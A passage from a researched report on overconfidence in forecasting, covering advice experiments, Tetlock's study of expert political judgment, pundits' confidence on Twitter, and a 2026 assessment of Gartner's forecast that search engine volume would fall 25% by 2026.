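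Advisers were more overconfident than people working privately, and still were in the tenth round. People working privately became less overconfident after a miss and advisers showed no sign of doing so, but the evidence for a difference between the groups was weak. Van Zant attributes the advisers' overconfidence to a habit of exaggerating when they want to look competent, without working out what a particular client rewards.

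Three more experiments examined whether they knew what they were doing:

- In the second study, 362 people gave confidence figures first as advisers and then in private, where a scoring rule based on the Brier score rewarded honesty. They lowered their figures in private, which suggests that they had knowingly inflated them. They did this only when the statement was about themselves ("There is a ___% chance that I can accurately tell you"). When the statement was about the stock, their public and private figures didn't reliably differ.
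- In the third study, 220 people followed the same procedure, but only some earned money when a partner hired them. Those people inflated their confidence, and the others did not. This counts against the theory that advisers exaggerate because they think clients find precise advice more useful.
- In the fourth study, 360 people gave ranges that were supposed to have a 90% chance of containing a photographed person's weight. The ranges contained it 61% of the time. People gave narrower ranges in public than in private if they could earn up to $10 by seeming expert.

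Van Zant also surveyed professionals whose jobs involve giving advice, in fields such as consulting, finance, law and IT, and analyzed responses from 94 of them. When asked about a time when convincing someone of their expertise mattered for their pay or job, 37% admitted to showing more confidence than they knew was justified, compared with 16% when asked about a time when it didn't matter. The survey used a payment method that rewards honest answers, but people may still have underreported such exaggeration because it is embarrassing.

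Deliberate exaggeration explains only a small part of the overconfidence in these experiments. In the stock study, average confidence was 82% among advisers and 81% among advisers and private participants together, but only 53% of all predictions were right. Most of the gap between confidence and accuracy was therefore present even among private participants, who had nobody to impress. Removing the commercial incentive would make advisers report their beliefs more honestly, but they would still be overconfident.

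### Why the results differ

Confidence helped sell advice in some experiments and backfired or made no difference in others. Differences in what the buyers could see explain much of this disagreement.

| Experiment | What buyers saw before deciding | What they knew about past accuracy | Effect of greater confidence or certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radzevick and Moore, four advisers | Each adviser's confidence, but not the advice | Errors in earlier rounds | More sales |
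| Sah and colleagues, free feedback | One adviser's advice and confidence | Everything, immediately | Lower ratings if wrong, no reliable effect on influence |
| Sah and colleagues, no feedback | The same | Nothing | Higher ratings and more influence |
| Sah and colleagues, feedback for a ticket | The same | Whatever they paid to learn | More influence, among those who didn't check |
| Gaertig and Simmons | The forecast, with or without a range | Past performance, in some studies | No benefit from leaving out the range |

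Guessers in the four-adviser market favored confident advisers even though they could learn who had been wrong, whereas participants with free feedback in the other experiment followed accurate advisers. One likely reason is that guessers had to keep track of four people with mixed results, while each participant in the other experiment had one adviser who was always right or always wrong. Guessers also had to choose before seeing any advice, so they had little to compare except the advisers' confidence figures.

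Gaertig and Simmons, by contrast, let people see the forecast itself, and compared a best guess with the same guess plus a reasonable range. Someone who gives only a best guess of 45 points hasn't claimed to be certain of it, whereas Radzevick and Moore's advisers competed on how precise they claimed to be. Buyers may well prefer a forecast with a range to one without, and also prefer the narrowest range when several sellers offer one. The 2023 studies didn't test the choice between ranges, which is closer to the one a client comparing research firms has to make.

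The advisers in the Gaertig and Simmons studies also had nothing to sell. Their ranges came from betting odds, past data and published models, so the stated uncertainty was honest. The studies are good evidence that an honest seller can state uncertainty without losing readers, but weaker evidence that sellers will do so, because Van Zant's advisers kept exaggerating even when it lost them business.

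### Forecasts that resolve years after the sale

A company that buys a five-year technology forecast is most like the participants who got no feedback, because it has to pay, and often renew, before it can check the forecast. Confident advisers had more influence on those participants than on any others, and accuracy had no influence on them.

Older forecasts could serve as a track record, but somebody has to find them, decide whether each one came true and allow for how hard it was to predict. This costs far more than a lottery ticket, though a mistaken technology contract also costs far more than a missed raffle. An independent review of analysts' predictions, like the one Greg Morley wanted, would make checking cheaper. But Sah and colleagues' results suggest that many buyers wouldn't pay for it, and that those impressed by an analyst's confidence would be least interested.

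Even a complete record may be too short to reveal overconfidence. Suppose an adviser always says 90% but is right 70% of the time, like the experts Tetlock described. Each correct forecast is 9/7 times as likely if the adviser's true rate is 90%, and each wrong one is three times as likely if it is 70%. A buyer who initially considers the two rates equally likely needs about 20 resolved forecasts, on average, before the odds against the adviser's claim reach 20 to 1. A buyer in a laboratory can see that many in an afternoon, but a client who sees two forecasts resolve each year would need a decade, and by then the firm may have different analysts.

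People learn about advisers when outcomes arrive quickly. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants' use of advice stabilized after about the first third of each block of trials. Technology buyers rarely see such a series of outcomes on similar questions. Van Zant notes that advisers, too, may wait months or years to learn whether a prediction was accurate. The advisers he studied failed to adjust even when they learned the answer after every round, so slower feedback is unlikely to work better.

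Other clients' opinions are a poor substitute for a record of outcomes. Researchers writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology asked one group of participants to rate advisers, hoping the ratings would keep a second group from expecting too much. The first group's ratings were too optimistic, and the second group became even more optimistic. A forecaster's reputation among customers could grow in the same way without any of the forecasts coming true.

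Students guessing weights are an imperfect stand-in for a company's technology buyers. Companies have more money at stake and more time to compare sellers, and a subscription also buys access to experts and advice on contracts. But the experimenters usually rewarded buyers for accuracy and didn't include any who had to persuade somebody else. A manager who needs a figure to support a budget request might find a precise number more useful than an honest range, even if the manager doesn't believe the number.

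For long-range forecasts, it may help clients to ask how likely an event is by a given date rather than how confident the analyst is in the prediction. In Van Zant's second study, advisers who were asked for a likelihood gave figures close to their private beliefs, although those beliefs were still overconfident.

Palmeira and Heath found that forecasters seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next, even if their average confidence is lower. An analyst who writes "will" in every prediction gives up this advantage. An honest forecaster's confidence should vary anyway, because the evidence is better for some predictions than for others.

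## Pundits in the news media and on social media

Most people who watch or read pundits never buy a forecast. News outlets sell their attention to advertisers, and a pundit who is often wrong loses nothing unless audiences or editors notice. Tetlock's *The Problem with Punditry* describes two views of whether they notice. Optimists think competition between outlets weeds out pundits with poor records. Skeptics think outlets cater to popular prejudices, so the best-known pundits may even be the least accurate. Tetlock collected experts' forecasts from 1984 to 2003 and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

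### How Tetlock scored the experts

Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and by 2003 he had collected 82,361 forecasts from them (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). Tetlock's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* gives the total as 28,000 predictions. Both numbers probably describe the same data, because a typical question had three possible outcomes and each needed its own probability.

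Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining strength at the next election. Seven points meant a 70% chance. Tetlock then measured the experts' calibration and their discrimination, which is the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't.

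The experts barely beat the lowest benchmark, a "chimp" that gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, and they did about as well as educated people forecasting outside their own specialties. They usually lost to simple rules that extended recent trends. *Ditch the 'Experts'*, Colvin's column in *Fortune*, reports that the best experts explained no more than 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 25% to 30% for crude rules and 47% for sophisticated statistical models. But the experts easily beat the Berkeley undergraduates who also took part, a result that Collins says commentators rarely mention.

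Overconfident experts can easily score worse than a chimp that gives every outcome the same probability. With three possible outcomes, the chimp's Brier score, averaged over the outcomes, is always 0.22, and lower scores are better. An expert who always gives 70% to one outcome, 20% to another and 10% to the third needs the favored outcome to happen about 52% of the time to match the chimp, if the other two are equally common. An expert who always gives 100% to one outcome has to be right two thirds of the time.

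The economist Bryan Caplan argues in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005) that Tetlock's questions were unfairly hard. Tetlock left out questions that experts would find too easy, so the results cover only matters on which experts disagree. Caplan accepts that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but not that they are overconfident about the core findings of their fields. His objection limits what the study shows about expertise in general, but it matters less for technology forecasts, because few clients pay to hear what their industry already agrees on.

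### Hedgehogs and foxes

Accuracy depended on how an expert thought, not on whether they had a doctorate, long experience or access to classified information. Tetlock described two styles of thinking with labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who took them from a line by the Greek poet Archilochus: "The fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing." Hedgehogs apply one favorite theory to everything and are confident in it. Foxes draw on many ideas, look for evidence against their own view and qualify their forecasts.

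Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs. Hedgehogs did worst on long-term forecasts in their own specialties. Tetlock told WNYC Studios that this was because they used their knowledge selectively to justify more extreme predictions.

Foxes also learned more from their mistakes. Tetlock compared how far experts changed their minds with how far they should have under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence. For example, an expert who is 80% sure of a theory might think a coup has a 90% chance if the theory is right and 30% if it is wrong. If no coup happens, the expert's confidence should fall to 36%. A typical hedgehog made only 19% of the required change, which here would leave confidence at 72%. A typical fox made 59% of it, which would leave confidence at 54%.

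| Measure | Hedgehogs | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the required change made after a wrong forecast | 19% | 59% |
| Share of the required change made after a correct forecast | 80% | 60% |
| Share of the group that the group's own average forecast beat | 95% | 70% |

The middle row comes from LeCompte's review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*. The first and middle rows together show that hedgehogs gave much more weight to their successes than to their failures, while foxes weighted both about equally. The last row shows that hedgehogs erred in different directions, so their errors largely cancelled when Tetlock averaged them.

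Hedgehogs complained that the scoring was unfair to people who make bold forecasts. Tetlock tried adjusting the scores to give extra credit for correct extreme forecasts, account for difficulty, and give partial credit for near misses. LeCompte reports that only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap.

Foxes were especially prone to overestimating the probabilities of detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then split the question into scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and for foxes it was 2.09. When the experts then adjusted their figures to add up to 1, foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Planning with detailed scenarios can therefore mislead open-minded people in particular.

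### How fame was related to accuracy

Tetlock writes that forecasters with the biggest media profiles "tended to lose to their lower profile colleagues". Journalists have often put this more strongly. Colvin wrote that fame was the only consistent difference between better and worse experts, and Begley wrote in *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong* that it was the best predictor of accuracy. But Begley also quotes Tetlock saying that the hedgehog–fox scale was the only trait that separated accurate forecasters from inaccurate ones.

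Stafforini's *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs* reproduces the book's effect sizes. Experts who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident, with a correlation of 0.37, and less prominent in the media, with a correlation of 0.28. Squaring these correlations shows that a balanced style accounts for about 14% of the variation in overconfidence and 8% of the variation in media prominence.

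Neither number directly measures the link between fame and overconfidence. If balanced thinking were the only thing connecting the two, their correlation would be 0.37 × 0.28, or about 0.10. The actual correlation could be larger, since outlets may choose confident people for other reasons. But these figures don't justify treating a pundit's fame as proof of unreliability.

Tetlock notes that the causation probably runs both ways. Overconfident experts may be more quotable, and they may be keener to appear. Experts may also exaggerate on purpose to please reporters, a defense that some hedgehogs offered. Tetlock examined it, and LeCompte reports that a desire to influence audiences was unrelated to being a hedgehog or to accuracy. The experts were answering a research survey with little at stake, so most had no commercial reason to exaggerate. As in Van Zant's experiments, much of the overconfidence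 seems to have been sincere. News outlets can still make public forecasts more overconfident by choosing experts who are already overconfident.

### Why experts, outlets and audiences all benefit

Tetlock describes experts who sound authoritative, media that care about ratings and an attentive public as "locked in a symbiotic triangle". Experts get publicity that helps them earn money, outlets get entertaining guests, and audiences get reassurance that somebody understands what is going on.

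Tetlock gave Knowledge at Wharton the example of a producer who might choose between two guests. One confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia within a couple of years. The other says that some forces destabilize the country and others hold it together, so little will probably change. The first makes better television, even though the second is usually the better forecaster. Producers can also book a liberal hedgehog to argue with a conservative one, which is entertaining but gives viewers no reason to prefer either forecast.

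Pundits rarely suffer when their forecasts fail. Hedgehogs often belong to a political or theoretical movement whose supporters help excuse their mistakes. They can argue that the event nearly happened, that it will happen soon, or that it was better to be wrong in that direction. Tetlock told WNYC that hedgehogs are overrepresented among those who made the most far-sighted predictions of the previous fifty years, even though their average record is worse. Winston Churchill, for example, warned about Nazi Germany in 1933 but was badly wrong about self-government in India, and people mostly remember the warning. Audiences who remember only successes make the same mistake as clients who hire whoever predicted the last extreme event.

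Most viewers don't think checking a pundit's record is worth the effort. They rely instead on fame or institutional affiliation, which may be poor guides to accuracy. Tetlock proposed tracking pundits' forecasts systematically, as people already do for weather forecasters. The economist Robin Hanson doubts there is much demand for this. In Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011), he notes that patrons who readily fund prominent academics show little interest in paying for forecasting competitions large enough to test them. He suspects that most of these patrons are buying an association with prestigious people and care little about accuracy.

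### Reasons to listen to hedgehogs

Tschoegl and Armstrong offer a more favorable explanation of why hedgehogs keep their audience. Tschoegl spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for clients of Swiss Bank Corporation. The fund managers he advised read several forecasters and wanted to know the range of plausible outcomes as well as the most likely one. He sums up their approach as consulting four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, then using the average and the spread, so a hedgehog who moved toward the consensus would be no use to them.

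This fits Tetlock's finding that hedgehogs' average forecast was close to foxes'. It also explains why a forecaster might need to sound convinced, since Tschoegl found that clients ignored forecasts that the forecaster admitted not believing. But it only works for people who consult several forecasters and get comparable numbers from each. Someone who watches two pundits argue on television hears too few forecasters and gets no comparable numbers from them.

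Pundits don't always make bold predictions. *The Predictive Power of Political Pundits* (2013) searched the transcripts of two Australian political programs, *Insiders* and *Meet the Press*, from the three months before the 2007 and 2010 federal elections. In 32 hours of television, it found only 20 forecasts that could be proved wrong, and judged 13 of them correct. Most pundits qualified their predictions too heavily for anyone to test them.

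The shortage of checkable forecasts is a more useful result than the hit rate because it suggests that these pundits were protecting their reputations, as Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of cautious forecasters would predict. Elections also settle many political forecasts within weeks, which might make pundits more careful about them than about forecasts for the next decade.

### Confident words and Twitter followers

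Tetlock's evidence can't separate what audiences want from what editors think they want. Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, tried to separate the two using sports predictions on Twitter (now X), where anyone could post and each user decided whom to follow. Their inspiration was Jim Cramer, a television stock-picker who said the investment bank Bear Stearns was fine a week before it collapsed.

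Starting a week before the 2012 baseball playoffs, researchers collected every tweet that named a team, its nickname or its city. From more than a billion tweets, they picked out 1.6 million predictions using patterns that recognize many versions of the same sentence. One pattern would match "the bears will totally destroy the dogs" but not "the bears will not destroy the dogs".

Smith and Wooten used the strength of a prediction's wording as a stand-in for confidence, based on an existing ranking of verb strength. Predicting that one team would "destroy" another counted as confident, while "beat" did not. They classified people who claimed sports expertise in their profiles as professionals if Twitter had verified their accounts, which it did for well-known people, and as amateurs otherwise. They then estimated how follower numbers varied with accuracy and confidence, controlling for account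 age, tweet frequency and engagement with others.

| Group | More followers with perfect accuracy | More followers with consistent confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professionals | 3.5% | almost 17% |
| Amateurs | 7% | almost 20% |

Amateurs, whom no network or newspaper had chosen, gained about as much from strong language as professionals did, so Smith and Wooten conclude that demand for confidence comes from the audience. If only professionals had gained, the reason might have been that editors promote loud guests, who then attract followers.

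That conclusion is partly justified. The amateurs show that people will follow confident forecasters without an editor choosing for them, but editors may still prefer confident forecasters themselves. Amateurs might also copy the style of television pundits, which their followers may have learned to enjoy by watching television. Accuracy was associated with a gain twice as large for amateurs as for professionals, but both effects were small, so the difference is weak evidence that editors make audiences care less about accuracy.

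### Problems with counting followers

The study is observational, so it can't show that strong language attracts followers. People may write more boldly once they have an audience. Most followers probably arrived before the playoffs, because many of the accounts were about three years old and the predictions covered only a few weeks. Strong language in October 2012 could explain those followers only if it reflected how the person usually wrote.

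A few weeks of baseball is also too short to measure accuracy. Smith and Wooten list six verified accounts, which made between 9 and 39 predictions each. The broadcaster Mike Greenberg used confident language in 53% of his 13 predictions and got 15% right, while Lou Holtz used it in 11% of his 9 and got 33% right. Someone tossing a coin would pick at least 9 winners out of 13 about 13% of the time. Noise in the accuracy figures tends to make the link between accuracy and followers look weaker than it is, and sensible followers would largely ignore a run of 13 games.

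Strong wording also doesn't necessarily express a high probability. "Destroy" describes a big win, and a fan might be less sure of a big win than of a narrow one. The study compares forceful predictions with plain ones, but doesn't test whether audiences avoid forecasters who give a team a 60% chance. In the experiments by Gaertig and Simmons, people disliked a hesitant manner but accepted honest probabilities.

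The election forecaster Nate Silver combined honest probabilities with a confident manner. In 2012, he gave Barack Obama about a 75% chance of re-election. When a television pundit criticized the forecast, Silver publicly offered him a $1,000 bet for charity. Silver was already well known for correctly predicting 49 of 50 states in the 2008 presidential election. He shows that a forecaster can become famous while giving probabilities, although Smith and Wooten note that the public saw such accuracy as exceptional.

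### From politics and sport to technology

Neither study covers technology or measures what pundits earn. Following someone on Twitter is free, so a taste for entertaining sports predictions is weak evidence about what a company will pay for. The Twitter study is probably better evidence about people who attract attention to a new technology than about those who sell research on it.

Tetlock's results may be more relevant because hedgehogs overpredicted change. In politics, they overpredicted changes both for the better and for the worse, so their errors partly cancelled out. Forecasts of a new technology are more often about how much it will grow, so overpredicting change would look like optimistic bias. If outlets prefer hedgehogs, the technology forecasts that reach the public would be too optimistic even if forecasters as a whole were not.

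But Tetlock also told Knowledge at Wharton that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. A pundit who says a device will transform every office within two years is likely to be wrong, but a cautious expert who expects little change in twenty years may also be wrong. Foxes did better in Tetlock's study partly because they expected things to stay mostly the same, an assumption that is safer when forecasting a government's majority than when forecasting the price of computing.

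Smith and Wooten studied sports predictions rather than stock picks like Cramer's because a stock-picker can always say that the price needs more time. Many technology pundits can make the same excuse, so a researcher repeating the study on them would first have to exclude every prediction without a date.

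## Industry analysts and the forecast that web search would fall by 25%

On 19 February 2024, Gartner (2024) announced that by 2026 "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" as people took their questions to AI chatbots. The forecast gives a date, a number and a subject, but a test of it still led to opposite headlines. A marketing agency published the test, which covered a million search terms, in July 2026. One trade publication reported that the decline had already passed 25%, while Ethan Collins (2026) compared the forecast with the same study in *AI Is Not Killing Google*.

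### What Gartner announced and why

The press release advertised a Gartner conference for technology marketers the following month and pointed clients to a longer report for subscribers. Gartner didn't say how many searches people were making in 2024, how it had arrived at 25% or what it meant by a "traditional" search engine. It left "traditional" out of the headline, which predicted a drop in "Search Engine Volume". Alan Antin, the analyst behind the forecast, said chatbots were becoming "substitute answer engines" and companies would have to rethink how they reached customers.

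Less than a month later, *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?* (Kantrowitz, 2024) reported Antin's reasons for the forecast. Kantrowitz, a technology journalist, had asked to interview him because he thought the number was "crazy". Antin began with ChatGPT, which had reached 100 million monthly users faster than any product before it. Kantrowitz objected that its growth had leveled off, and Antin agreed. Antin also said that Gartner did not count searches itself, and that other companies put the total at more than 8 billion a day.

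Antin also agreed that ChatGPT's existing users could not produce such a fall. A 25% fall would be 2 billion of the 8 billion daily searches, so each of the 100 million users would have had to replace 20 searches a day. His argument therefore relied on companies that had not yet acted. There were more than 1.5 billion iPhones, and Apple could put a chatbot on all of them with one software release. Each iPhone owner would have to replace only about 1.3 searches a day. Kantrowitz pointed out that Google was paying Apple $18 billion a year to be the iPhone's default search engine, which gave Apple a strong reason not to add a chatbot.

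The forecast therefore depended on a decision by Apple, but the press release used the word "will", so a client who read only the release could not have known about the condition. Apple connected ChatGPT to Siri, the iPhone's assistant, in December 2024 but kept Google as the default search engine.

Datos, a company that sells web browsing data, cast early doubt on Gartner's forecast in *Predicted 25% Drop In Search Volume Remains Unclear*. It compared visits to Google, Bing, Yahoo and OpenAI during 2023 and found that Google's share fell only from 91.5% to 90.7%. The typical visitor to OpenAI's site tried it a few times and then stopped. Datos concluded that 2026 was much too soon for a 25% decline.

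That doubt about the forecast has held up better than the reasoning behind it, since chatbots did not turn out to be a passing novelty. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that Google's Gemini app had reached a billion users by October 2026. Antin was right that people would adopt chatbots quickly, but he also assumed that a question asked of a chatbot usually replaced a web search.

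### Google's searches and revenue

Google does not regularly publish a count of searches, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has described the trend to investors. In April 2026, he said queries were "at an all-time high" (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*). In July, he said that AI Mode, a chatbot-style version of Google's search page, was adding to the total (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Kanchwala reported that in October he said queries were growing faster than at any time in five years.

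Pichai's claim that queries are rising is probably true under whatever definition Google uses, because a chief executive who misleads investors about the company's main product takes a serious legal risk. But Pichai has an obvious interest in telling investors that search is healthy, and he gave no figures outsiders could check.

Search revenue is easier to check, and it bears on the other half of Gartner's forecast, that search marketing would lose market share to chatbots. *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (Forrester, 2026) reports that growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, when revenue reached $63.35 billion. Google blamed the slowdown on several things, including exchange rates, the end of the football World Cup and the lower revenue from AI Mode queries compared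 with ordinary ones.

Duane Forrester, who discloses that his company measures how visible brands are in AI answers, argues that this last cause is the only one that will keep growing. Even so, a market whose revenue grows by 12% a year does not look like one losing a quarter of its volume. AI does seem to have begun affecting the business, mostly inside Google.

### Searches per person

The best evidence for Gartner's forecast is the number of searches per person. Datos and SparkToro, an audience research company, track tens of millions of desktop users. Their report for the last quarter of 2025 showed that searches per user had fallen by nearly 20% in the United States but by only 2% to 3% in the European Union and Britain, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site for marketers.

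Gartner did not limit its forecast to one country, so the American figure covers only part of it. The report also leaves out phones, and the total number of searches can rise while each desktop user makes fewer. Chatbots may not explain the whole American fall either, since AI tools accounted for only 0.77% of desktop activity in the same report, up from 0.42%, while traditional search accounted for about 10%. Either one chat replaces many searches, or people are also searching less for other reasons.

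UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes research in which people who started using chatbots made 21.7% fewer searches in traditional engines. Even if everyone who searches had adopted a chatbot and cut back as much, total searches would have fallen by less than the 25% Gartner forecast. The fall could grow as chatbots improve, but this estimate makes a 25% drop by 2026 look like an upper limit rather than a central forecast.

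Other evidence suggests that many people use both chatbots and search engines. *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026) reports that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google. Search Engine Journal reported that informational searches, in which people want an answer rather than a particular website, made up 65.12% of American searches in the second quarter of 2026, up from 59.69% a year earlier. These searches should be the easiest for chatbots to replace, so Antin's theory implies that their share should shrink.

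### The study of a million keywords

Fractl, a marketing agency, made the best-known attempt to check the forecast against search data. With the trade publication Search Engine Land, it compared the search volume of 1,010,848 keywords in April 2026 with their volume a year earlier. The keywords came from 379 brands in eight industries. Each had at least 10,000 searches a month, and together they had 35.4 billion. Fractl counted a keyword as declining if its volume had fallen by more than 15%, and as growing if it had risen by more than 15%.

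Fractl announced that the forecast decline had "already been surpassed, reaching 29%", and PPC Land wrote at the top of its report that search volume had declined by 29% over the past year. But 29% is the share of searches that used declining keywords (10.29 billion of the 35.4 billion a month), not the amount by which searches fell. If people used only two keywords, and one fell from 50 searches to 40 while the other rose from 50 to 60, the total wouldn't change, but by Fractl's method, 40% of search volume would be in decline.

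Fractl also says, in the same list of findings, that search isn't dying. The growing keywords had 10.31 billion searches a month, slightly more than the declining ones. Fractl subtracted the smaller total from the larger to get a net change of 16.8 million, which it calls "essentially flat". PPC Land also reported this, a few sentences after its claim of a 29% decline.

The subtraction is also flawed because it compares the sizes of two groups of keywords, not the number of searches each gained or lost. Fractl says the declining keywords lost 41% on average. If 10.29 billion is their volume after that loss, and the average applies to their total volume, they lost about 7.1 billion searches a month. The growing keywords would have had to more than triple in volume to offset that loss. If 10.29 billion is their volume before the loss, they lost about 4.2 billion, and the growing keywords would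 have needed to gain 41%. Fractl doesn't report how much the growing keywords gained. The remaining keywords, with about 14.8 billion searches, could also have risen or fallen by up to 15%.

So the study doesn't establish that search volume was flat, or that it fell by 25%. A fixed list of popular keywords is also a poor guide to total search volume if people are changing how they search. Pichai says that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones. Someone who types a whole sentence about flat feet instead of "running shoes" has stopped using a popular keyword but is making just as many searches.

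Fractl's survey of 1,004 American consumers is clearer evidence against Gartner's forecast. 70% said they used AI tools more than they had a year earlier, but only 17% said they used traditional search less. Even if that 17% had stopped using search completely, total searches would have dropped by only about 17%, assuming they had searched as much as everyone else and nobody else cut back. People may misremember how often they search, but they would have to be very wrong for the total to have fallen by a quarter in that year.

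The keyword study is more useful for showing where chatbots compete with search. Among searches that compare products, 36% were in decline, compared with 19% of general informational searches. Of the eight industries, financial technology had the largest share of searches in decline, at 37.7%, and lifestyle had the smallest, at 15.2%. Fractl's explanation is that people who ask a chatbot to suggest a couch still search for the shop afterwards, while people who ask it to define an insurance deductible have no reason to search again.

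### What "by 2026" and "traditional search" leave open

| Measure | Period | Change | A fall of 25%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's total queries, according to Google | To the third quarter of 2026 | Fastest growth in five years | No |
| Searches per desktop user, United States | To the end of 2025 | Down nearly 20% | No, but close |
| Searches per desktop user, EU and Britain | To the end of 2025 | Down 2% to 3% | No |
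| Traditional searches by people who adopted chatbots | After adoption | Down 21.7% | No |
| Fractl's share of volume on declining keywords | Year to April 2026 | 29% | Measures something else |
| Google's queries without AI Mode | Since February 2024 | Google publishes no figure | Unknown |

The last row matters because Gartner's forecast covered only "traditional" search. Google counts AI Mode queries as searches, but a person typing into AI Mode is using a chatbot. If Google's total queries have grown by 10% since the forecast and AI Mode handles about 32% of all queries, then traditional queries have fallen by 25%. Nobody outside Google knows whether AI Mode's share is that large.

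Google is also making traditional search harder to distinguish from AI search. Datos warned in 2024 that this might happen. Pichai said in July that Google had combined AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary results, with AI Mode into one search experience. If pages with an AI summary no longer count as traditional, Gartner could claim a far larger drop than 25%. But in 2024 Gartner contrasted search engines with the chatbots replacing them, and Kantrowitz took the forecast to mean chaos at Google. Few readers would have expected Google's own searches to rise.

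The date is also vague. "By 2026" could mean before 2026 began, which would make the forecast due on 31 December 2025, or by the end of 2026, a year later. One of Gartner's predictions from October 2025 is more precise, giving "the end of 2026" as its date. Fractl's comparison starts in April 2025, which leaves out the first fourteen months after the forecast.

It is also unclear whether 25% is a minimum or an estimate. If American searches fell by 20%, a forecast of "at least 25%" was wrong, but an estimate of 25% was off by only five percentage points, and a marketer who planned for it would have been well prepared. For Europe, the same estimate was off by more than 20 points, and a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

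The most natural reading of the forecast is that people would make a quarter fewer searches on engines like Google, and on that reading it most likely failed. If it did fail, and "will" meant certainty, its Brier score would be 1, the worst possible. Gartner could have avoided this ambiguity by naming a data source, a starting month and a probability.

Gartner's own later research also casts doubt on the forecast. In a press release on 20 January 2026, Gartner (2026) said that chatbots and similar tools were "far from replacing traditional channels". In a survey of 377 American consumers, only about a third thought that chatbots were as effective as search engines for learning something new. 31% spent more time searching because of AI summaries, and 16% spent less. Emma Mathison of Gartner's marketing practice told marketers not to think of AI as a replacement for traditional search. The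 press release did not mention the forecast from two years earlier.

### Visits to websites did fall

Gartner's supporters could reply that the advice was better than the forecast. Marketers and publishers earn money from clicks to their sites rather than from searches, and those clicks have fallen steeply. UCLA Anderson Review cites an analysis by SparkToro in which up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website. Business Insider's traffic from unpaid search results fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. PPC Land reports that small publishers (1,000 to 10,000 daily page views) lost 60% of their visits from search over two years.

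A publisher who took the forecast seriously in 2024 and looked for other ways to reach readers would have benefited, though for a different reason from the one Gartner gave. People kept searching, but Google answered more of their questions on its own page. The reason matters because a company that expected its customers to leave Google would have moved its budget to chatbots, whereas one that expected fewer clicks might have paid for advertisements on Google or tried to appear in its AI summaries.

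Part of the decline may have other causes. Business Insider's figures start seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google changed how it ranks pages several times in those years.

### What Gartner gained from the forecast

Kantrowitz wrote about the forecast because it seemed extreme, and a prediction that search would fall by 5% would probably not have earned Antin an interview. According to Fractl, trade publications and marketing agencies' presentations then cited the number for months, and it probably also reached many companies' internal strategy memos. Fractl gained publicity by testing the forecast. A bold figure can therefore attract attention both when a firm publishes it and when others argue about whether it came true.

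Gartner publishes such press releases for free, and earns most of its revenue from subscriptions and about a tenth from conferences. The press release for the search forecast advertised a subscriber report and a conference. The forecast's accuracy would affect Gartner's revenue from these sources only if subscribers remembered the forecast and cared about it when they renewed. Nobody has published evidence on whether it won or lost Gartner any clients.

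Gartner's incentive also differed from the one in Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest model, where the most accurate forecaster wins the prize. Gartner's forecast got most of its attention in the first months, when nobody could know the outcome, so an extreme number benefited the firm whether or not it was right.

### Other forecasts from the same firms

Analyst firms have also made the opposite mistake and underestimated newcomers. According to *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge* (Campbell, 2015), Gartner expected in 2009 that Nokia's Symbian would be the leading phone operating system in 2012. Gartner put Apple's iPhone in fourth place, then lowered it to fifth, behind BlackBerry. By 2012, Symbian and BlackBerry were at the bottom of the market.

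IDC's forecast that Windows Phone would overtake the iPhone shows how a firm can stick with a failing forecast. Campbell says that IDC first set the date at 2015 and a year later moved it to 2016, while Tech Monitor gives 2016 as the original date. Campbell adds that in May 2015, IDC still expected Windows Phone to take market share from Apple and Android.

Analysts forecasting the phone market trusted large, established companies and underrated the newer ones that displaced them, whereas Gartner expected a newcomer to displace an established company in search much faster than it did. Someone who had learned from the phone market that analysts are too cautious would have been more inclined to believe Gartner's forecast of a 25% fall.

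The firms' best-known wrong forecasts about spending, Gartner's on PC sales in 2009 and Forrester's on advertising in 2018, were too pessimistic. Forrester had warned of "a painful correction" for agencies, but advertising spending grew by 4.1% in the United States and faster in Britain. Together with the phone forecasts, these errors suggest that analysts don't always exaggerate growth. Analysts may instead find dramatic change, in either direction, more appealing to predict than a continuing trend. But journalists and a competitor chose these cases because the forecasts were wrong, so the cases can't show how common such errors are.

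### The Hype Cycle

Gartner's most famous product, the Hype Cycle chart, is a kind of forecast. Each year Gartner places new technologies along a curve that rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs to a "plateau of productivity", where a technology is in ordinary use. Gartner also estimates how many years each technology will take to reach the plateau.

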